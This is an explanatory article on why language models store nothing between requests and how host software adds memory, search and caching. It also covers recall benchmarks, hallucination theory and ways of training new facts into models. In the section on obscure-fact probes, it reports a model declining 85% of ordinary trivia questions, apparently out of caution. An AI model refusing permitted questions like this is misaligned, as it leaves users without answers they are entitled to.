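# Why language models cannot store user information or look up facts by themselves, and how memory, search and tools are attached to them

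## How a language model processes a conversation and what it keeps

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and computes which text is likely to follow. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the chat products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all run on such models. The model itself has nowhere to save what a user types and no connection to a database or the web. When a chat product recalls a user's name or finds this morning's headlines, ordinary software around the model has saved or found that information and added it to the text the model receives.

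### Tokens, weights and one function

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word (in English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word). Inside the model, a token is an integer that gives its position in a fixed vocabulary. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight integers 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, where both 17s represent the digit 2.

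What the model computes from these integers is a single function:

p(next token | tokens so far; weights)

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function returns, and large models have billions of them. The function takes the whole sequence so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and applies the function again. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The process, called inference, stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the message.

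Training uses the same function and adds a step. The training program runs the model over existing text, looks at the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient of [−log p(actual next token)]

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient shows how much each weight contributed to the error. Later stages of training use other measures of error but change the weights in the same way. Inference omits the subtraction that changes the weights, so they stay the same however long a user talks to the model. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who says that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same Claude file, which "never changes and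 is immutable once loaded".

Programmers call a component stateless if it keeps nothing from one request to the next, and Willison recommends thinking of language models as stateless function calls. Today's chat models are stateless because of how companies build and run them, but other neural networks need not be. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research designs, such as Titans, that update some of their parameters while processing input.

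### A user gives her name

Suppose a user types "My name is Ana." Her message goes first to the host application, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, stores data and displays the answers. The host application assembles a prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. In the gpt-oss format, the prompt opens with a block of general information, which includes today's date because the model has no clock. Ana's message follows, between markers that open and close the user's turn. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates a continuation, such as "Nice to meet you, Ana.", followed by a stop token. The host application displays this reply and saves a copy.

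Then she asks, "What is my name?" If the host application sent only those four words, nothing in the input would favour "Ana" over any other name, so the application sends the whole conversation again. The second prompt contains the same opening block, the user turn "My name is Ana.", the assistant turn "Nice to meet you, Ana.", the new user turn "What is my name?", and the marker that opens a new assistant turn. Because "Ana" now appears twice in the input, the model gives it a high probability and outputs the right name.

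The next day Ana starts a new chat and asks the same question. This time the prompt consists of the opening block, the question and the opening marker. The weights have not changed since yesterday, and nothing in them or in the prompt links this user to the name Ana. A well-trained model will reply that it does not have her name, but a worse one may make one up. Products with a memory feature answer correctly because the host application adds saved notes about the user to the new prompt.

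Developers who build on Claude reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, they must by default send the full conversation history with each request. Anthropic also lets them write the assistant's earlier turns themselves. A developer could send an invented history in which the user introduced herself as Bea and the assistant greeted her by name, and the model would continue from there because it has no record of its own to check the history against.

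Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can disappear in the same way. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to remove it from the history once the model has given its final answer. If the user then asks how the model reached that answer, the model has only the answer to work from and must write a new explanation. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the history by default, which uses more tokens.

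The same division of labour holds when a model does more than chat. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, is a host application that lets a model read files and run commands on a developer's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex writes even the name of the current folder into the prompt. When the model outputs a request to run a command, Codex runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message for the user instead of another request.

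### What resending costs

Let every turn, question and answer together, take m tokens. In turn t the model has to process the t − 1 old turns and the new one, so t·m tokens. Over T turns that makes

m + 2m + … + T·m = m · T(T + 1)/2

At 200 tokens a turn, a conversation of ten turns contains 2,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 11,000 in total. A conversation of twenty turns contains twice as much text, and the model processes 42,000 tokens. Agents such as Codex process more tokens for the same number of turns, because each command they run requires another query with the whole history attached, and a single turn can include hundreds of commands.

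A model can also process only a limited number of tokens in one request. This limit, called the context window, covers the prompt, the answer and any reasoning in between. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens. Ten turns of 200 tokens fit in that window, but an eleventh brings the total to 2,200, so some of the text has to be removed.

Windows have become much larger since then. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date to November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, enough for 5,000 of Ana's turns. Filling it one turn at a time, with the whole conversation resent each time, would mean processing about 2.5 billion tokens. However, Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens rises, an effect it calls context rot.

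When a conversation outgrows the window, the outcome depends on the host application. Anthropic's API rejects a prompt that is too long. Chat interfaces can drop the oldest messages first, which in the example would mean dropping the one with Ana's name in it. Codex uses compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items once the conversation passes a set length. Ana's name is kept if the shorter list includes it.

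### Caches and stored conversations

Most of those 11,000 tokens are repeats, and providers have found ways to avoid paying for all of them. How this works depends on attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. At each attention layer the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to and including i, turns the comparisons into proportions, and mixes the values in those proportions:

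outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ , where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Both sums run over the tokens from 1 to i, and d is the length of a key. A token's key and value depend only on the weights, the token itself and the tokens before it. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the earlier keys and values, so the server can keep them in a key-value cache. Without this cache, the server would have to process the entire prompt again for every token of the answer.

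Prompt caching carries this over from one request to the next. OpenAI keeps the keys and values for the start of a prompt, called the prefix, and reuses them if a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The match has to be exact because changing one early token can alter every key and value after it. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match.

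Caching makes a repeated prefix much cheaper. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards, storing a prefix costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and on most of them reading it back costs 0.1 times that price. Processing the same prefix in ten requests then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, instead of 10 times. A prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens to be cached, a length that Ana's chat reaches only in its sixth turn. By default, OpenAI guarantees to keep a cached prefix for at least 30 minutes. Bolin notes that with regular cache hits, the cost of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, although the amount of data that Codex sends over the network still grows with the square of that length.

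To benefit from the cache, the host application has to send the prompt again from its first token, including Ana's name, so the cache is not a memory of her. It saves computation on text that is already in the request but cannot supply text that is missing. Her new chat may match the old one through the opening block, but the two then diverge, and the keys and values computed from her name go unused. If OpenAI wiped the cache, the model would compute its answers the same way, but more slowly and at a higher price. Zhoubian and colleagues accordingly class key-value caches as transient states of a computation, not as storage in their own right. Cached tokens also take up as much of the context window as other tokens.

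Providers can also store the conversation itself. Google's *Interactions API* comes with an example very close to Ana's. One request contains "Hi, my name is Phil.", and the next contains "What is my name?" and the ID number of the first. Google's server uses the ID to retrieve the history, so the developer doesn't have to resend it. Without the ID, the second request would start a new chat. Google keeps these records for 55 days for paying customers and one day on the free tier.

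OpenAI offers a similar ID and stores responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to conversations that a developer saves as lasting objects. The stored text goes back into the model's input on every turn, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input each time. Anthropic added its version, message threads, as a beta on 2 November 2026; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Not every host application uses such a service. When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, it still sent the whole history with each request, partly so that customers who forbid OpenAI to retain their data could use it.

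None of these arrangements counts as learning, because the weights don't change and a request sent without the history gets no benefit from it. Willison has heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT hoping to train a better bot, and he calls this a waste of time. He adds, however, that many providers reserve the right to improve their models with what users type, and few are clear about what that involves. (OpenAI promises not to train on data sent through its API without explicit consent.) Even if Ana's sentence ended up in a future training set, it would affect a later version of the weights, and she could not count on that model to produce her name when asked.

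### Three places for information, two missing abilities

Information that shapes an answer can be in the weights, the prompt, or an external store, which is any database, index or set of files outside the model. The weights hold information learned in training and are the same for every user. The prompt holds what the host application put into a single request. An external store can hold anything for as long as its owner likes, but it affects an answer only after the host application copies part of it into a prompt. Google's record of Phil's conversation and the copy of Ana's chat that her host application saved are both external stores.

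Where information is stored matters most when it has to be corrected or deleted. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) judge that external stores give the strongest support for tracing where an item came from, controlling who may use it and proving its deletion. They rate storage inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion. If Ana changes her name, somebody can edit her entry in a database, but the model's weights contain no separate entry for her to edit.

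The model lacks two separate abilities. It cannot save Ana's name anywhere that lasts beyond the request, and it cannot look up outside information. When asked for today's exchange rate, it can draw only on its weights, which stopped changing when training ended, and on the prompt, which may not contain the figure. Adding one ability does not add the other. A chat product with web search but no user store can report the exchange rate, but it will not have Ana's name tomorrow. If a product saves notes about its users but has no search, it will greet her by name and may then give her a rate that is a year out of date.

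Han and colleagues point out that a system with a long context window, or a component that fetches documents, can still lack reliable long-term memory, because a person or program has to decide what to store, when to revise it, which of two conflicting entries to believe and what to delete. The host application needs a way to make these decisions, as well as disk space, before it can include Ana's name in tomorrow's prompt.

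## GPT-3: facts held only in the weights

OpenAI tested GPT-3 without a search engine, a database or saved notes about users. Any fact in its answers had to come from its weights or the text of the prompt, so its scores show how well a model can perform with training alone.

### Text that ends in 2019

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The Common Crawl part began as 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly archives from 2016 to 2019. Filtering for quality and removing near-duplicates cut it to 570 gigabytes, or roughly 400 billion tokens.

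The training run didn't use these sources in proportion to their size. It made 3.4 passes through Wikipedia, which has only 3 billion tokens, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Joe Biden won the US presidential election in November 2020, months after OpenAI published GPT-3. No training text reported the result, so no weight update made his name more probable after the words "The winner of the 2020 election was". The model will still complete that sentence, perhaps with the name of a candidate who was often mentioned in text from 2019.

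GPT-3 can't look the result up either, because computing the next token doesn't involve opening files or sending network requests. It can output the words "searching the web" or a plausible web address, but this text has no effect unless a host application acts on it.

### Closed-book scores beside a retrieval system

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 three closed-book tests, in which the model has to answer from its weights alone, without the documents that a system may consult in an open-book test. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions. In the few-shot version of each test, the weights stay fixed and the prompt gives some solved examples from the same dataset (typically 10 to 100 fit in the window), followed by the question to answer.

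For comparison, Brown and colleagues list two systems fine-tuned (trained further) on question-answering data. T5-11B is a closed-book Google model with 11 billion parameters. RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, fetches passages from an index of 21 million documents and gives them to a model before it answers. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
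|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (open-book, fine-tuned) | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
| T5-11B, best version (closed-book, fine-tuned) | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 14.6 | 14.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3, one example | 23.0 | 25.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3, several examples (few-shot) | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

RAG scores 14.6 points higher than few-shot GPT-3 on Natural Questions and 4 points higher on WebQuestions, but 3.2 points lower on TriviaQA.

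The form of the questions is part of the explanation. Solved examples raise GPT-3's score by 27.1 points on WebQuestions and 15.3 on Natural Questions, but by only 6.9 on TriviaQA. The examples are about other questions, so they add few of the facts that the test requires. They show the kind of answer the dataset expects, so many of the facts behind the extra points must already have been in the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the first two datasets was unfamiliar to GPT-3. RAG did not have this disadvantage after its fine-tuning.

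Brown and colleagues also point out that Natural Questions tends towards very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia. Quiz writers probably favour widely known facts, which many web pages repeat. A model can reliably recall a fact only if it appeared often in training, whereas a search index needs only one page with the right answer.

GPT-3's lead on TriviaQA is small enough to call for some caution. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They found that the remaining questions had little effect on the results of most of their tests.

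OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million parameters. Scores on all three datasets rise smoothly with model size, which suggests that larger models absorb more facts.

### How many bits fit in a weight

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need training data whose information content they can calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A program drew each attribute at random from a fixed list: 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. Picking one item out of n takes log₂ n bits, so each person's attributes contain

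log₂ 67,200 + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 46.6 bits

The name and the pronoun add a few more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million such people. They used each model's accuracy to calculate how many bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and types of data, or roughly one invented person for every 25 parameters. To reach that level, training had to present each fact about 1,000 times, in varying sentences. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. One pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that a single pass through Wikipedia presents the capital of the United States 1,000 times.

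In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 random tokens instead of language. Each token was drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and nothing in the data helped to predict it. A model that has memorised a sequence gives its tokens high probabilities, so a compression program can use the model to store the sequence in fewer bits. Morris and colleagues counted the bits saved. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

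Applied to GPT-3, the two results give a range for the most it could store:

175 billion × 2 bits = 350 billion bits ≈ 44 GB
175 billion × 3.6 bits = 630 billion bits ≈ 79 GB

That is between 8% and 14% of the 570 GB of filtered Common Crawl text.

The two figures differ because the experiments measured different things. In the biography experiments, the model also has to learn English sentences, and only bits that belong to a name or an attribute count. In the random-token experiments, there is no grammar to learn, and every bit saved counts, even if the model could never use it to answer a question. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how much factual knowledge a model can hold.

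A 2026 experiment by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues supports the claim that a model's capacity grows in proportion to its number of parameters, although their paper, *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, disputes it. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures each, and looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each new entity in their data also got its own entry in the model's vocabulary table, which made up 99% of all parameters in the largest runs. When Basareh and colleagues include the table, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every dataset of 1,560 facts or more.

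The comparison between 44 to 79 GB and 570 GB is still rough. The 570 GB of text contains much less information than its size suggests, because English is predictable and web pages repeat each other. GPT-3's training covered only 44% of that text, about 250 GB, plus the books, Wikipedia and the other web pages. GPT-3 also uses its weights for grammar, translation and arithmetic. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

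The comparison does rule out that GPT-3 contains a copy of its training text, but Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate suggests that it had plenty of room for the facts in that text. They estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters, but it failed on 70% of Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues wondered whether those questions were testing the limits of its capacity, but a lack of repetition seems the likelier cause. A fact that appears in only one Wikipedia article came up three or four times in GPT-3's training, far fewer than even 100.

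Junk text in the training data can also reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

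### Rare facts need large models

Experiments with synthetic biographies don't show how well deployed models recall real facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as the year a particular museum opened. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each, using a series of six models from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model in the series answers it correctly and the second does not. For nearly all questions in tier 7, none of the six models answered correctly.

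After removing 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy ≈ 0.159 · log₁₀(number of parameters) + constant

A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and a doubling adds about 5. The line accounts for 91% of the variation between models.

Li then asked whether newer models store facts more efficiently. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that depends heavily on reasoning, the gain was about 2 points a month. A small model from 2026 can thus reason far better than one of the same size from 2023, but its recall of obscure facts is hardly better.

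How well models recall a fact seems to depend on how often text states that particular fact, not just on how famous its subject is. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's set, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year only 47% of the time. Thousands of pages mention a well-known bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models recall the founding years of journals better than those of towns, probably because many more documents repeat the journals' years. Li had no access to the models' training data, so this explanation relies on indirect measures such as Wikipedia page views, which correlated fairly strongly with recall (r = 0.77) in a subset of 78 questions.

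Li's numbers are best treated as approximate. When Li uses the line to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, and near or above a trillion parameters the line is based on only a few open models. Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model on the ladder had answered them and a larger one had not, which makes accuracy look more dependent on size than it might be in an unfiltered set. Li found no detectable gain, but the upper end of the confidence interval still allows a gain of about 4 points a year.

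Refusals also distort the scores, because Li scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero. In tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, a gap that may reflect greater caution more than lost knowledge. Li adopted this scoring rule after two outside readers checked an earlier version of the work. They found that its code did not score the tiers as the text described, and that the size estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers.

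### Why a model guesses where a database returns nothing

A database stores each fact in a record, so a program can print "not found" when someone asks for a birthday and no record matches. A language model has no such records to check. If training never linked a woman to a date, the probability after "Her birthday is" spreads over all the plausible dates, and the software still picks one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Such hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, can occur even when the training data contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the statistics of training imply a minimum rate of them.

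Their proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear in it exactly once. Then about a fifth of the birthdays one comes across next will belong to people who are not in the sample at all. The share of facts that appear once, called the singleton rate, is thus an estimate of how much is missing. For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, Kalai and colleagues show that with at least 99% probability

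error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms come to about 1 percentage point, so the model gets at least 19% minus δ wrong.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, pushes δ towards zero, because if scaling the probabilities up or down would fit the text better, training keeps adjusting the model until rescaling no longer helps. Training a model to predict text well therefore also makes it guess about facts it could not learn.

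The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no pattern could predict, and models fresh from pretraining, as GPT-3 was. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. Invented references to well-known books and articles must therefore have some other cause, such as a model that fits its data poorly. Kalai and colleagues also reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. Anyone could build a system that answers from a question-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of language.

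Developers can therefore reduce guessing in the later stages of training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades its models for the fact that so much of it remains. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing becomes

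p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90% a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure does better to decline.

Li's data suggest that training can greatly change this behaviour. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to answer a question from the three hardest tiers correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98 to 99% of the time and otherwise declined. The small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in 3 to 4% of such cases. Declining is safer for the user than inventing a date, but it leaves the question unanswered.

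### Closed-book scores in 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures recall and guessing separately. Its 3,000 questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and models answer them without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as neither. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

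Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model with under 2 billion parameters, comes next with 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

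Scores were much lower a year earlier. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, which gave it a net score of 13. Version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so the newer scores come from a harder test.

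This progress is compatible with Li's finding that models of a given size have not improved, if the leading models have grown. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series, recalls as much as an open model with 3.5 trillion parameters would (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The leading companies mostly keep their models' sizes secret, so outsiders can't check whether the models have grown. More refusals could explain part of the rise in net scores, because replacing a wrong answer with a refusal raises the net score without adding a fact. They can't explain the rise in accuracy from 54% to 79%, which requires more correct answers. Letting a model reason before it answers improved recall by an average of 2.3 points across the 30 pairs of models Li compared.

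## Training new facts into a model

GPT-3 learned everything it could recall through training, so a provider might try to store what users say in the same way. It could collect the day's conversations, fine-tune the model on them overnight and serve the new weights in the morning. Ana's name would then be stored somewhere in those weights. The first problem is that training on new facts can damage the model's recall of facts it already learned.

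### New facts go in slowly and damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which facts were new to their model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They took questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" from a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked the model each question ten times, each time after a different set of four solved examples. On each attempt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. If all 170 were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown (36% of the dataset). If the most probable answer was right all ten times, they classed it as highly known (24%). The remaining facts fell in between.

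They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, in which the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100%. The test questions covered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the score measured how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its test score usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test score had fallen. A simple formula accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores:

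accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the run with this mix, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was worst when every training example was unknown to the model. That model's accuracy on test questions about highly known facts fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A model trained only on highly known facts went from 98.7% to 98.4%, so the length of training alone did not cause the loss.

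Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early, filtering out the unknown examples, or changing their answers to "I don't know". All three limit the damage by keeping the new facts out of the model. They suit a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but don't help a provider who wants the model to store Ana's name.

### Why similar names collide

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but the effect has also appeared in others. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the smallest, recall of facts outside the training set rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned 8,000 new facts.

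To find the cause, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers like Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its recall of real places by 39 points, while learning facts about the random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

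Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating recall as a lookup. Inside the model, each subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it, and similar names have similar keys. Suppose training adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, the score of any answer y to a question about Milan then changes by

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

η is the step size, k is a key, u is the list of numbers for an answer and ū is the average of those lists under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is large, the update also makes the model more likely to answer Greece for Milan, and after enough such updates Greece becomes more likely than Italy. A random identifier's key overlaps little with Milan's, so the same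 update made for the identifier barely changes the prediction for Milan.

They also found a remedy called *self-distillation*, which keeps a frozen copy of the model and adds a penalty to the training error whenever the new model's probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the forgetting from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well (the gap was under 1.5 points). So learning new facts does not have to cause the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues measured, at least for a few thousand facts in a small model.

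Interference between names probably doesn't explain all of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, because the damage spread to types of question missing from the training data. The facts with random identifiers were just as unknown but did little harm, which is evidence against guessing as the main cause of forgetting, though guessing still matters for facts the model never had.

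*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) took 3,468 ordinary chat examples and removed claims that the base model could not consistently recall. When the fine-tuned model was asked for biographies of 500 people, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. Much of the improvement came from answering less often, since the model refused 252 of the requests instead of 4 and the number of supported claims fell by half.

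### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same articles

A provider could skip training and give the model the relevant text with each question. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches using 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training cutoffs. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. One set of models trained on the relevant Wikipedia articles for at most five passes. For another set, a retriever added passages from those articles to each question.

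| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on ten paraphrases | Unchanged, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Plain fine-tuning raised two models' scores by a few points and left Llama 2 scoring worse than guessing. Retrieval beat fine-tuning by a wide margin for all three models. Fine-tuned models given retrieved passages also scored lower than the original models given them. With retrieval, Mistral scored 81.0% after plain fine-tuning and 87.5% without it.

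The test favored retrieval because GPT-4 had written each question from a passage in the index, so the index always contained the answer. The models are also small and date from 2023. Still, the fine-tuned models were trained on the same articles, and retrieval did much better.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model needs to see a fact many times in varied wording. Ana gave her name only once, so to train it into the model, the provider would have to generate many versions of her sentence, while retrieval needs only the original.

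### Changing only a few weights

Most of a model's weights have nothing to do with any particular fact, so researchers have looked for ways to change only the ones that matter. The best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, 2022), treats one matrix W in the middle of the model as a table of keys and values. Suppose a town elects a new mayor. ROME computes the key k\* that the town's name produces and finds a value v\* that makes the model output the new mayor's name. It then changes the matrix so that k\* returns v\*:

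W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ chosen so that W′k\* = v\*

The matrix C summarises the keys found in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change small for common keys. A later method, MEMIT, calculates thousands of edits together and spreads them over several layers.

The formula also shows why errors accumulate over many edits. For any other key k, the edited matrix returns Wk plus an error of Λ(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is zero only if the two keys don't overlap, as measured by C. A single edit may change the model's facts about neighbouring towns too little to matter. But after thousands of edits to the same matrix, the small errors add up for every old fact, and the model gives a wrong answer once their sum is large enough to make that answer score higher than the right one.

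Researchers judge an edit by its reliability (the model gives the new answer), generality (it also does so when the question is reworded) and locality (other answers stay the same). In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2026) say that achieving all three at large scale is still a challenge. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds one neuron, whose weights a second network generates for each question. They report better results than existing methods on all three measures, particularly locality. This method doesn't quite write a fact into the model, because a separate component holds the fact and supplies it when needed.

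Sparse memory fine-tuning relies on a memory layer built into the model before pretraining. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.3 billion parameters has a million slots in this layer, and each token reads only a few of them. To add a new fact, the training program counts how often the fact's text uses each slot and compares the counts with those for ordinary text. It then updates only the 500 slots most specific to the new fact and leaves alone those that help with grammar or general knowledge.

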